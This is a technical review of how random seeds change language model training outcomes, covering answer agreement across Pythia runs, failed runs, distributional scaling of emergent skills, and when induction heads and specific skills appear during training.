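Two models with equal scores may still answer different questions correctly. The fifty Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, let us compare both scores and answers. The researchers tested the models on eight multiple-choice tasks. On four, models of every size did no better than guessing. On the other four, larger models generally did better, and models of the same size had similar accuracy, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters.

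The individual answers were much less consistent. To measure agreement, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two models will sometimes match by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that two models always give the same answer, and a κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. At the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance. A κ of 0.5 then means that they pick the same option 62.5% of the time, so retraining with a new seed would change more than a third of the answers.

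Agreement between seeds had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong default answers. Strong agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the models have learned a skill.

Multiple-choice answers reveal only which option a model ranks highest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They used five seeds at each of the same five Pythia sizes and 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions p and q of two models:

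KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. If one model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that the divergence between seeds goes through four phases. It barely changes until about step 16, while the models still treat all tokens as almost equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256 it falls sharply, as every model learns to predict tokens by how common they are, regardless of the preceding text. It rises sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, as the models begin to use context. After step 2,000 it slowly declines again, starting at about the time when models get better at using earlier parts of a long text to predict what follows.

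During the third phase, the loss continues to fall, but models trained with different seeds become less alike in how they predict text. A smooth loss curve from one run, or even identical curves from several, therefore cannot show that models trained with different seeds have learned the same things.

In the last phase, runs of larger models converge faster, while runs of the smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, one of the two unusual runs at 410 million parameters. If that run affected the result, it probably made the large models look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why they converged more.

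Convergence is also uneven across words. Models trained with different seeds come to make similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions differ more for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they end up further apart than they were before training. An average over all tokens can hide this because it gives most weight to common ones.

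Disagreement between models that differ only in their seed shrinks slowly as the models get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when they pool the predictions of several models. In the public families of such models, disagreement was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.14 and 0.20. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 27% to 37%, and halving the disagreement takes between 32 and about 150 times as many parameters. There is no sign of a size above which all seeds produce the same model.

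Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that as models grow, the errors that all seeds share shrink faster than the disagreement between seeds, so a larger part of each model's remaining error is specific to its own training run. Models trained from different seeds also disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, as one would expect from the results for image classifiers and BERT on unfamiliar data.

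### Runs that fail

Sometimes a new seed produces a model that is clearly worse than the rest. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for such cases on the four tasks where their models scored above chance. They marked a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

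Both failures happened at the largest size, but that is not enough to show that larger models are less stable. If size had no effect, two failures among fifty runs would still fall at the same size 18% of the time. The forty successes at the smaller sizes are not conclusive either, because ten successes at any one size are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Statistics of the weights showed that the two runs had departed from the usual course of training long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance from these statistics only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a run would have avoided little of the training. They also needed the runs with other seeds to know what the usual course was.

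Failures were much more common in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin trained eight models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a public web corpus, changing only the initialisation and data order. Five finished with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values are better. The other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. These three also predicted the last word of a passage less accurately, scoring 15% to 21% compared with 25% to 27% for the other five.

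Three failures in eight runs give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 9% to 76%, so the experiment cannot establish how unreliable the recipe is. Oskin describes the recipe as ordinary and does not identify a cause for the failures. One difference from Pythia is that Oskin used 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per training step, while Pythia used 1,024 sequences. Smaller batches make the direction of each update noisier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* suggests that large batches are one reason its seeds differed little. None of these experiments tested whether larger batches would have prevented Oskin's failures.

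A researcher who had trained only the model with a perplexity of 21.6 might not have recognised it as a failure, since that value looks poor only beside the others. That mistake could also have led to wrong conclusions about interpretability. Oskin measured how well a model's weights reveal which inputs activate its components, and the three failed models scored 41 to 49, while the five successful ones scored 34 to 38. The failed models seemed easier to interpret because they had lost much of the variety in their internal representations. Oskin avoided this error by separating the runs by quality before he measured anything else.

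A run that trains normally is thus a fair guide to its recipe's average benchmark score, but a much weaker guide to individual answers or to behaviour on unfamiliar data. A stable average also doesn't show that every seed has acquired the same skills. Suppose that 20 questions in a 2,000-question test require a particular skill, and that half of all seeds produce models that answer all 20 correctly while the rest produce models that answer none. This would change the total score by one point and add a standard deviation of half a point, about the same as the variation on GSM8K or MMLU, so the average would look stable even though half the seeds had not acquired the skill.

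## Hundreds of runs near the size at which a skill appears

To find a skill that only some seeds acquire, researchers have to test for it directly, at sizes where some models succeed and others fail, with enough seeds to count both outcomes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports tests of this kind, mostly on models small enough to train hundreds of times. Its central claim is that a skill can seem to appear suddenly at a certain size when the only change is a gradual one in the probability of learning it. Zhao, Saphra and Kakade first presented the work in a 2024 workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. Zhao, Qin and colleagues expanded it under the same title in 2025, and the final version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

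### Counting and adding beyond the training length

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must write every whole number from the first to the second. Given 5 and 9, it should write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences contained at most 30 numbers, and the main test used sequences of 60.

The second task is addition with two changes to the usual notation. The model writes the answer starting with the units, so that each carry is available when it is needed, and a label before each digit shows its position. For 34 + 28, the input is "a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8" and the output is "a1 2 a0 6". Training covered numbers of up to 35 digits, and the main test used 40-digit numbers. In both tasks, an answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

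Testing on longer sequences than those in training makes this an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the test examples differ systematically from the training data. Earlier work had shown that the seed strongly affects results on longer sequences. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a 25-million-parameter model ten times on additions of up to 40 digits. The best run reached more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit additions. All ten runs had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Zhou and colleagues also combined three initialisations with five data orders. Results differed between data orders even with the same initialisation, although some initialisations seemed to do well with almost any order.

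Fifteen runs of one model are too few to show how the pattern of success and failure changes with size. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained models of every size from 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width, which here depends on the number of attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the components that select the earlier tokens a model draws on. For addition, one series had six layers and one to twelve heads per layer, and the other had eight heads per layer and one to twelve layers. With 200 runs, the 95% margin of error for a success rate is at most about seven percentage points, small enough to tell a gradual rise from a jump.

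### Smooth curves and jumps

Zhao and colleagues first drew the kind of graph that most laboratories publish, with one run at each size and the same seed number throughout. They then ranked the seeds by two measures from the BIG-Bench project:

linearity = I / (root mean square of the steps)

breakthroughness = I / (root median square of the steps)

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one. Scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have a linearity and a breakthroughness of 4. Scores of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.98 and 1 have a linearity of about 2.1 but a breakthroughness of 50, because the size of the one large step does not affect the median.

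On the counting task, seed 205 gave the most linear curve and seed 93 the most abrupt one, even though both runs used the same data and settings. Someone who saw only one of them would conclude either that counting improves steadily with size or that it emerges at a threshold, depending on which curve they saw.

These two curves are the extremes of 250, so they do not show how often a laboratory would get a misleading graph. The seed number 93 does not itself make models learn abruptly, because initialisations at different sizes are unrelated even when they share a seed number. Each curve is effectively a series of separate draws. The full set of scores at each size is better evidence. At many sizes the scores are bimodal, with one group of runs near zero, another group with high scores, and few in between. A curve jumps when one model comes from the low group and the next from the high group.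 It looks smooth when successive models all come from the same group and that group's scores improve gradually.

### A mixture of failures and successes

If the runs fall into two groups, the average score at a given size is

average = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the success probability, s the average score of successful runs, and f the average score of failed runs. Size can affect each of the three quantities separately.

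Suppose successful runs score 0.90 and failed runs score 0.02. If a slightly larger model raises the probability of success from 0.45 to 0.55, the average score rises from 0.42 to 0.50, while the most common score (the mode) rises from 0.02 to 0.90. A laboratory that trains one model is more likely to get a score near the mode than near the average, because no run scores near 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on an addition task. The mode rose sharply at one size, whether they increased width or depth, while the average rose much more evenly. They also counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%, then plotted the share of successful runs and the average score among them. Both mostly improved gradually, although the step from two layers to three was abrupt. The 20% cutoff is a choice (they used 50% for a counting task), but it has little effect on the number of successful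 runs when few runs score near it.

In the workshop paper, Zhao and colleagues had reported that greater depth makes success on the addition task more likely, while greater width improves the scores of the runs that succeed. On the counting task, however, width also changed the probability of success, sometimes lowering it.

### A worked example with four sizes

As a made-up example, suppose a recipe succeeds with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at four increasing sizes, and a laboratory trains one model at each. It will see a clean jump at the third size only if the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.34. The table gives the probabilities of the other outcomes, rounded to two decimals.

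| What the laboratory sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean jump at the second size | 0.15 |
| Clean jump at the third size | 0.34 |
| Clean jump at the fourth size | 0.23 |
| A success followed by a failure at a larger size | 0.25 |
| The same result at all four sizes | 0.04 |

The laboratory has a 71% chance of seeing a clean jump, even though the success probability has no threshold. If a second laboratory repeats the study with new seeds, the chance that both see a clean jump at the same size is only 19%. Two published thresholds could therefore differ even if the data, architecture and scoring were the same.

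Training with a few more seeds will not necessarily correct the impression. If the laboratory trains three models at each size and plots the median score, the probability of a clean jump rises from 71% to 87%. The median shows a success whenever at least two of the three runs succeed, so it exaggerates the difference between sizes where success is likely and sizes where it is unlikely. Plotting the average score or the number of successes would bring the graph closer to the true probabilities.

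Reporting the best of several runs, by contrast, moves the apparent threshold towards the smallest models. With ten seeds at each size, at least one succeeds 65% of the time at the smallest size and 97% of the time at the second smallest. Researchers therefore cannot compare best-of-ten results, like the 100-digit additions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, directly with thresholds from single runs.

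### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

Zhao and colleagues looked for the size at which the gradual rise in success probability begins. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance to compare the whole distribution of scores at each size with the distribution at the largest size. For two equal-sized sets of runs, this distance is the square root of the average squared difference in score between runs of the same rank, when each set is ranked by score.

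This measure suits the purpose because it responds when some runs start to succeed, but hardly changes when successful runs become the majority. In a simplified case, every run at the largest size scores 1, and each run at a smaller size scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The distance between the two distributions of scores is then √(1 − p). When p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the most common result changes from failure to success, but the distance only falls from 0.714 to 0.700. When p rises from 0 to 0.3, the distance falls from 1 to 0.84, although most runs still fail.

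The distance also fell sharply when the models reached three layers in one series and two heads per layer in the other. All runs at smaller sizes had failed, but at these sizes a group of highly successful runs appeared, without an intermediate stage of moderately good scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is the minimum capacity needed to learn the task at all. The mode jumped only at a larger size, where success became slightly more likely than failure.

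Two thresholds are therefore easily confused. The recipe can produce the skill once a model reaches the minimum capacity (claim 2), but the model must be larger before the recipe usually produces it (claim 3). One run per size is likely to miss the first threshold, because most models just above it fail to learn the skill.

Counting is the clearest example of a task for which a model can be too small. With one layer, every seed counted almost perfectly up to the training length of 30 but failed at 60, whatever the width. Zero successes in 250 runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success probability of up to about 1.2%, so the experiment cannot prove that one layer is incapable of the task. The sizes tested also limit what the experiment can show about how abrupt the transition is, because a model cannot have two and a half layers and going from one head to two doubles the width.

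### When a larger model is less likely to succeed

As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models at a fixed depth, average accuracy rose, fell over a range of widths and then rose again. It fell because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the successful runs continued to improve.

Suppose that as model size increases, the probability of a successful run drops from 0.8 to 0.5, while the score of successful runs rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and failed runs score zero. The average score falls from 0.56 to 0.40, even though the best models improve. A researcher who trains only one model at each size might attribute the decline to something that larger models do worse, or might see an improvement and miss the decline.

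Other researchers have found benchmarks on which large language models get worse with size and then recover. Zhao and colleagues propose their counting task as a way to study this pattern on a small scale, but they did not show that the declines in large models have the same cause. Single runs are hard to interpret because a failure at a larger size proves neither that the smaller model's success was a fluke nor that size has stopped helping.

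### Why runs end in two groups

A plausible explanation is that a model can fit the training data in more than one way, only some of which work on longer sequences. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) examined such a case by training small two-layer models to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the initialisation. Every model sorted lists of 16 perfectly.

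Gatmiry and colleagues then disabled the second layer's attention heads in each trained model. The models split into two tight groups. One group still sorted lists of 16 perfectly, so those models had learned to sort with the first layer's attention alone. The other group's accuracy fell to around zero, so those models needed both layers. Only the models that used both layers could sort much longer lists.

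The reason is that numbers in longer lists are closer together. When numbers are drawn from 1 to 512, neighbouring values in the sorted list are about 30 apart on average in a list of 16, and about two apart in a list of 256. Models that used only one layer of attention could not sort runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists, but short lists with such runs are so rare in training that this weakness barely affected the loss. In many of the models that used both layers, the first layer handled close neighbours and the second handled larger gaps. There is also evidence that the first layer gave the second an upper limit for the next number, which narrowed its search.

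This supports the idea that a seed can determine which procedure a model learns, not just how well it learns one. It also explains why test scores at the training length do not reveal the difference. But the more elaborate procedure did not always work better. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number in a list, those that relied on one layer handled longer lists better. In a third task, dividing an amount into coins, the models did not fall as clearly into separate groups, and the link between procedure and performance was weaker.

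Gatmiry and colleagues could also steer models towards either sorting procedure by changing the scale of the starting weights in different layers. The chance of success therefore depends on the whole training recipe, including how the starting weights are generated, and may differ between laboratories that train models of the same size with different initialisation methods.

### Whether the scoring creates the two groups

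An exact-match score could make runs look more divided than they are, for the same reason that it can turn a smooth improvement into a jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the models without a right-or-wrong cutoff. For each test sequence, they took the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token, and then averaged this over all sequences:

score = (1/n) × Σ (lowest probability of a correct token in sequence j)

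Here n is the number of test sequences, and the sum runs over all of them. The corresponding error score uses the highest loss in each sequence.

They used the worst token because an average over tokens would hide the failures they wanted to detect. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 at 59 positions and 0.01 at one, the average is 0.98. The lowest probability, 0.01, shows that the model is likely to get the sequence wrong.

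The runs still formed two groups on both tasks, most clearly in addition. In counting, the failed runs' losses were more spread out. For example, about 25% of counting runs failed at two layers, where the two accuracy groups were most distinct, and the failed runs' losses formed a broad bump.

Judging whether a graph has one peak or two is somewhat subjective, since its shape depends on the width of the bars or the amount of smoothing. Zhao and colleagues also used the dip test, which depends on neither. It starts from the curve that gives, for each score, the share of runs at or below it. The test measures the largest vertical gap between this curve and the closest one that a single-peaked distribution could have. The gap is small if one peak fits well, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the runs have one score and the other half have another. A gap too large to arise by chance from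 a single-peaked distribution is evidence of separate groups.

A significant dip does not by itself prove that the runs learned different procedures. Even a continuous score can exaggerate small differences, and the lowest probability in a long sequence is a demanding score. The division is less likely to be an artifact of the score because it appears on both a probability scale and a loss scale, which exaggerate differences in different places. Experiments that disable part of a model, like the one on sorting, provide more direct evidence about procedures.

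### Multiple-choice questions in larger models

Because training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further. Each new seed changed the random values, but all other weights started from the same pretrained values.

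The training data mixed English news text with practice questions for MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exams. The 2025 version of the experiment used 20 seeds per setting. The final version used 80, except for the data mixtures with the larger model, which stayed at 20 because of the cost. In the 2025 version, the results for the smaller model depended strongly on the share of MMLU questions:

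| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most seeds score close to 0% |
| 10% | One group fails to answer in the required format; another scores 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All seeds score above 25% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not produce a valid option. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether a model learned to answer in the required format, which is a narrower skill than answering exam questions correctly. The smaller model scored 39.5% on MMLU before the reset, so it already had at least some of the necessary knowledge.

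Adding practice questions had much the same effect on the success rate as using a larger model. When the mixture contained 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, while all 20 runs of the larger model scored above 25%. With 20 successes in 20 runs, the 95% lower bound on the larger model's success probability is 86%. However, the models differed in more than size, because Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller one for two passes through the data and the larger one for five so that both would converge.

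Zhao and colleagues could distinguish groups of poor runs by their loss, a continuous score, although these runs all had similar accuracies near zero, so in this case the strict accuracy score hid divisions between runs rather than creating them.

### Two rules for forming a question

In the last experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," a model could move the first auxiliary, or it could identify the main verb and move its auxiliary. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

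The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Moving the main auxiliary produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All the question examples in the training data were ambiguous, so they did not favour either rule. The out-of-distribution test contained only sentences on which the rules disagree. A model that follows the main-auxiliary rule scores about 100% on this test, and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores about 0%. Both score about 100% on ambiguous sentences.

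Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting. As model size increased, performance again rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped for others, which extends the finding from arithmetic to a linguistic skill. The two groups are easy to interpret because each rule determines the answer to every test sentence. An exact-match score is unlikely to produce this split from small differences in token accuracy.

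The training data also contained statements that the model had to copy. Following earlier work by Qin and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues varied the kinds of statements included. Some had a clause in the middle, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", which encourages a model to represent the structure of the sentence. Others had the clause at the end, and a model can handle these using only patterns of neighbouring words. The copied statements never showed how to form a question, but they could affect which rule the model learned.

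### How far the results extend

The evidence for counting and addition is about as strong as experiments of this kind can provide. Hundreds of runs at each size show that at many sizes the probability of success is well above zero and well below one, and that a single run per size can put the threshold in the wrong place. But these models are very small. The addition models have between about 0.3 million and 42 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, by a common rule of thumb (12 × layers × width²). The tests also use sequences longer than any in training, and results on such sequences tend to differ widely between seeds.

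Some failed runs may also have failed only because of when they were tested. *Extrapolation by Association*, a 2025 study of length generalization, trained models on additions of up to 16 digits together with related tasks of up to 32. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated considerably during training, while accuracy on shorter ones remained stable. Zhou and colleagues saw similar fluctuations in their longer additions. A success rate measured at one training step cannot distinguish runs that never learned a general procedure from runs that would have passed a little earlier or later.

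The MMLU experiment uses larger models and a real benchmark, but it repeats only part of training. All runs of one size share the weights below the reset layer, which probably removes some of the variation that full retraining would produce. But ordinary training never involves attaching a random layer to a finished model, and doing so may cause failures of its own. Without full retraining, we cannot tell which effect is larger. Zhao and colleagues called for tests with models trained from scratch.

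Baherwani and colleagues found that success depended on the random seed in Pythia models trained from scratch, though all ten seeds solved a repetition task at 160 million and 410 million parameters. They tested no models above one billion parameters. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, and the results show little sign of separate groups. But ten runs at a single size could easily have missed the range of sizes in which outcomes divide.

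The argument against single runs weakens as the success probability rises. If a skill is well within a model's capacity, nearly all seeds may acquire it, so one run will usually give the right answer. In the illustrative series, a single run gives the more common result 90% of the time at the largest size, but only 60% of the time at the third size. Zhao and colleagues advise against judging what a given size can do from a single model. Their advice applies mainly to failures and to claims about reliability, since one genuine success is enough to show that a model of that size can acquire the skill.

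A laboratory with one run per size usually doesn't know how far its models exceed the minimum capacity for a given skill. A model could be large enough to learn addition with almost every seed and still be near the threshold for a harder skill. Researchers don't know whether results near that threshold fall into two groups for models with many billions of parameters, as they do for counting and addition.

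## When a skill appears during training, across seeds and data orders

A success rate describes runs at one moment, usually the end of training. Checkpoints also show the step at which a run acquired a skill. That step can be treated as a property of the recipe only if runs with other seeds acquire the skill at about the same step (claim 4). How much the timing varies between seeds depends on what researchers time. Some internal mechanisms form at nearly the same step with every seed, while the ability to complete a particular prompt can appear early in one run, late in another and never in a third.

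### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in a text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a story has introduced a Mrs Quillfeather, the head lets the model complete the name when "Quill" next appears. The mechanism normally needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to record which token came before each position.

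Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported that induction heads form abruptly, in a narrow window early in training, in models of any size with at least two layers. They also argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give that window as 1 to 3 billion tokens. In earlier experiments by Aoyama and Wilcox, the heads appeared anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, so the narrow window could not hold for every training recipe.

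### A law for when the heads form

To find out what moves the window, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size and the context length, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. Most models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 350 million parameters.

At each checkpoint, they gave the model a random string of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. For every token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. The best head's score stays low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. They fitted three straight lines to this curve and defined the point of emergence as where the first two lines meet.

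With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens. Aoyama and colleagues then added six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to 35 models in all:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here N is the number of training tokens at which the heads start to form, B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000.

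For a small experiment with B = 16 and C = 1,024, the other two factors are 5.74 and 13.9, so N is about 46 million tokens. At 16,384 tokens per step, that puts emergence near step 2,800. Pythia's recipe has B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the factors are 78.8 and 18.1, and N is about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly 390 steps of 2.1 million tokens each. Pythia thus needs 18 times as many tokens but only a seventh as many steps, so a laboratory could not use either count from one recipe to predict emergence under the other.

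The prediction for Pythia comes slightly before the window from 2022, perhaps partly because the formula marks the beginning of the rise. A researcher could easily miss an event this early. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, on either side of the predicted point, but the earliest checkpoint of OLMo, another public model family, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

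Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because a token count is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted steps instead, for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

Model size had no statistically significant effect on the timing, but the confidence interval doesn't rule one out. It ranges from 26% fewer steps to 33% more for a model ten times larger.

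### Three seeds per recipe

Aoyama and colleagues ran six of their recipes with three seeds each. The table converts the logarithms in their results into steps and tokens. The last column shows one standard deviation as a percentage.

| Batch size | Context length | Steps | Tokens | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 16% |
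| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 8% |

Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread for any one recipe. If all six recipes have the same true spread, pooling the results gives an estimate of about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 17%. With a spread of 10%, a second run would reach the point of emergence within about 30% of the first run's token count 95% of the time. Changing the recipe moves the point much further, since the token counts in the table differ by a factor of 20.

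The measurement is less precise than these percentages suggest. Checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart from 10 to 100 million tokens, and 100 million apart after that. For every recipe in the table, the spread across seeds is smaller than the gap between checkpoints, so the measured spread depends on where the fitted lines meet. The experiment is therefore better at ruling out large differences between seeds than at measuring small ones.

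The two recipes with the shortest contexts have the widest spreads. They are also the closest to failure, because no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Timing may become less predictable as a recipe approaches the point where the skill no longer forms, but six recipes with three seeds each are only weak evidence for this.

### Repeated pairs of words

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur within a text. Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by varying the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair, while keeping batch size and context length fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads and a steeper rise. The effect on timing was not statistically significant, but the estimated correlation was −0.64, so the experiment does not rule out that repetition also makes the heads appear earlier.

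They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real English, which let them control two properties separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In a grid of 60 models with different combinations, induction heads formed when both values were high enough. The fitted boundary is

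reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If only 1% of tokens are repeats, the next token has to match 89% of the time for heads to form, but if 90% are repeats, 16% is enough. This match rate, or reliability, matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Heads formed with a repeat frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, even though 9% of the controlled tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

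Each combination in the grid had one model. This matters little far from the boundary, where whole regions of neighbouring models had the same result. Near the boundary, another seed might have turned a failure into a success, so the boundary's exact position is less certain than its general shape.

### Single skills in ten Pythia runs

Baherwani and colleagues timed a narrower event, the step at which a model first answers one particular prompt correctly. They used the ten public Pythia runs at each of five sizes. They found this point of emergence by binary search, testing a checkpoint halfway through training and then repeatedly halving the interval that contained the change. This works only if a model keeps giving the right answer once it has found it, and they checked that it does.

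There were four tasks:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string of digits and then the same string without its last digit, which the model must supply.
- **In-context repetition.** A word that the tokenizer splits in two, such as "atten-" and "tion", has appeared once, and the model must complete it the second time.
- **Pattern completion.** The model continues a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification.** After a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a present to", the model must choose "Mary".

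On the copying task, the skill emerged at steps scattered throughout training, even among runs of the same size, and in some smaller models it never emerged. Larger models succeeded more often and, on average, earlier. The other tasks showed the same general pattern, although in-context repetition emerged early even in small models. Baherwani and colleagues graph the scatter but don't give a standard deviation, so it can't be compared numerically with the 10% for induction heads.

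Training stops at step 143,000, so a run that would have learned the skill at step 160,000 counts as a failure. An average that leaves out failed runs makes small models seem to learn the skill sooner than they do. The advantage of larger models may therefore be greater than such an average suggests.

Timing also varied between prompts within a single run. A model could solve one copying prompt thousands of steps before another, even though both seem to test the same skill. All ten of the largest models, with 410 million parameters, solved the main copying prompt, but only seven solved every copying prompt. The step at which "copying" emerged is therefore specific to one seed and one prompt.

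A difference in measurement may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the regular timing of induction heads, which do this kind of string copying. Aoyama and colleagues looked for a head that attends to the right place, while Baherwani and colleagues required the model to rank the right token above every alternative. A model may have a working induction head that still influences the output too weakly to put the right token first. The early success on in-context repetition, the task most like the induction-head test, fits this explanation.

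### What changes when a skill appears

To find out what changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before the point of emergence with the first one after it. An attention head computes a pattern of weights over the earlier tokens, then uses it to collect information from them. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's pattern. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint with one head's pattern replaced by the recorded one, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. They used the rise in the probability of the correct token to measure how much that head's new pattern mattered.

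The researchers discarded heads that had merely shifted attention towards the first token of the prompt, a common change that carries little information about the task, and selected the 16 with the largest effects from the rest. Replacing the attention patterns of these heads together recovered most of the improvement, and using more heads recovered more than using fewer. For copying, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head gave substantial weight to "John" before the change and most of its weight to "Mary" afterwards.

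The earlier checkpoint could thus already do much of the task once it attended to the right tokens. This helps explain why the change is abrupt, but not why the attention pattern appears much earlier with one seed than with another. To study that difference, Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks for which they knew the correct pattern.

In one of these, the model was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on three input bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had learned which inputs determined another output bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits in a different order and at different times. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the long flat periods disappeared.

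The models had the most trouble with rules that used about half of the input bits. One would expect this if learning involves a search among possible patterns, since there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose three and one way to choose all 16. With 32 input bits, the models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest rules, where each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

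A longer context also made the search harder. In the other artificial task, the model had to apply a simple rule to three neighbouring cells in a row. The flat period grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. This appears to contradict Aoyama and colleagues, who found that induction heads formed after fewer steps when the context was longer. Their explanation is that, in ordinary text, a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also supplies more tokens per step and more repeated pairs.

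Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, which would explain why models with more heads learned faster. In a simple version of this idea, each of H heads has the same small chance r of finding the pattern at every step. The average wait is then 1/(Hr) steps, and the standard deviation is equally large. If the average is 20,000 steps, chance alone will lead one run in ten to find the pattern within about 2,100 steps and another one in ten to need more than 46,000.

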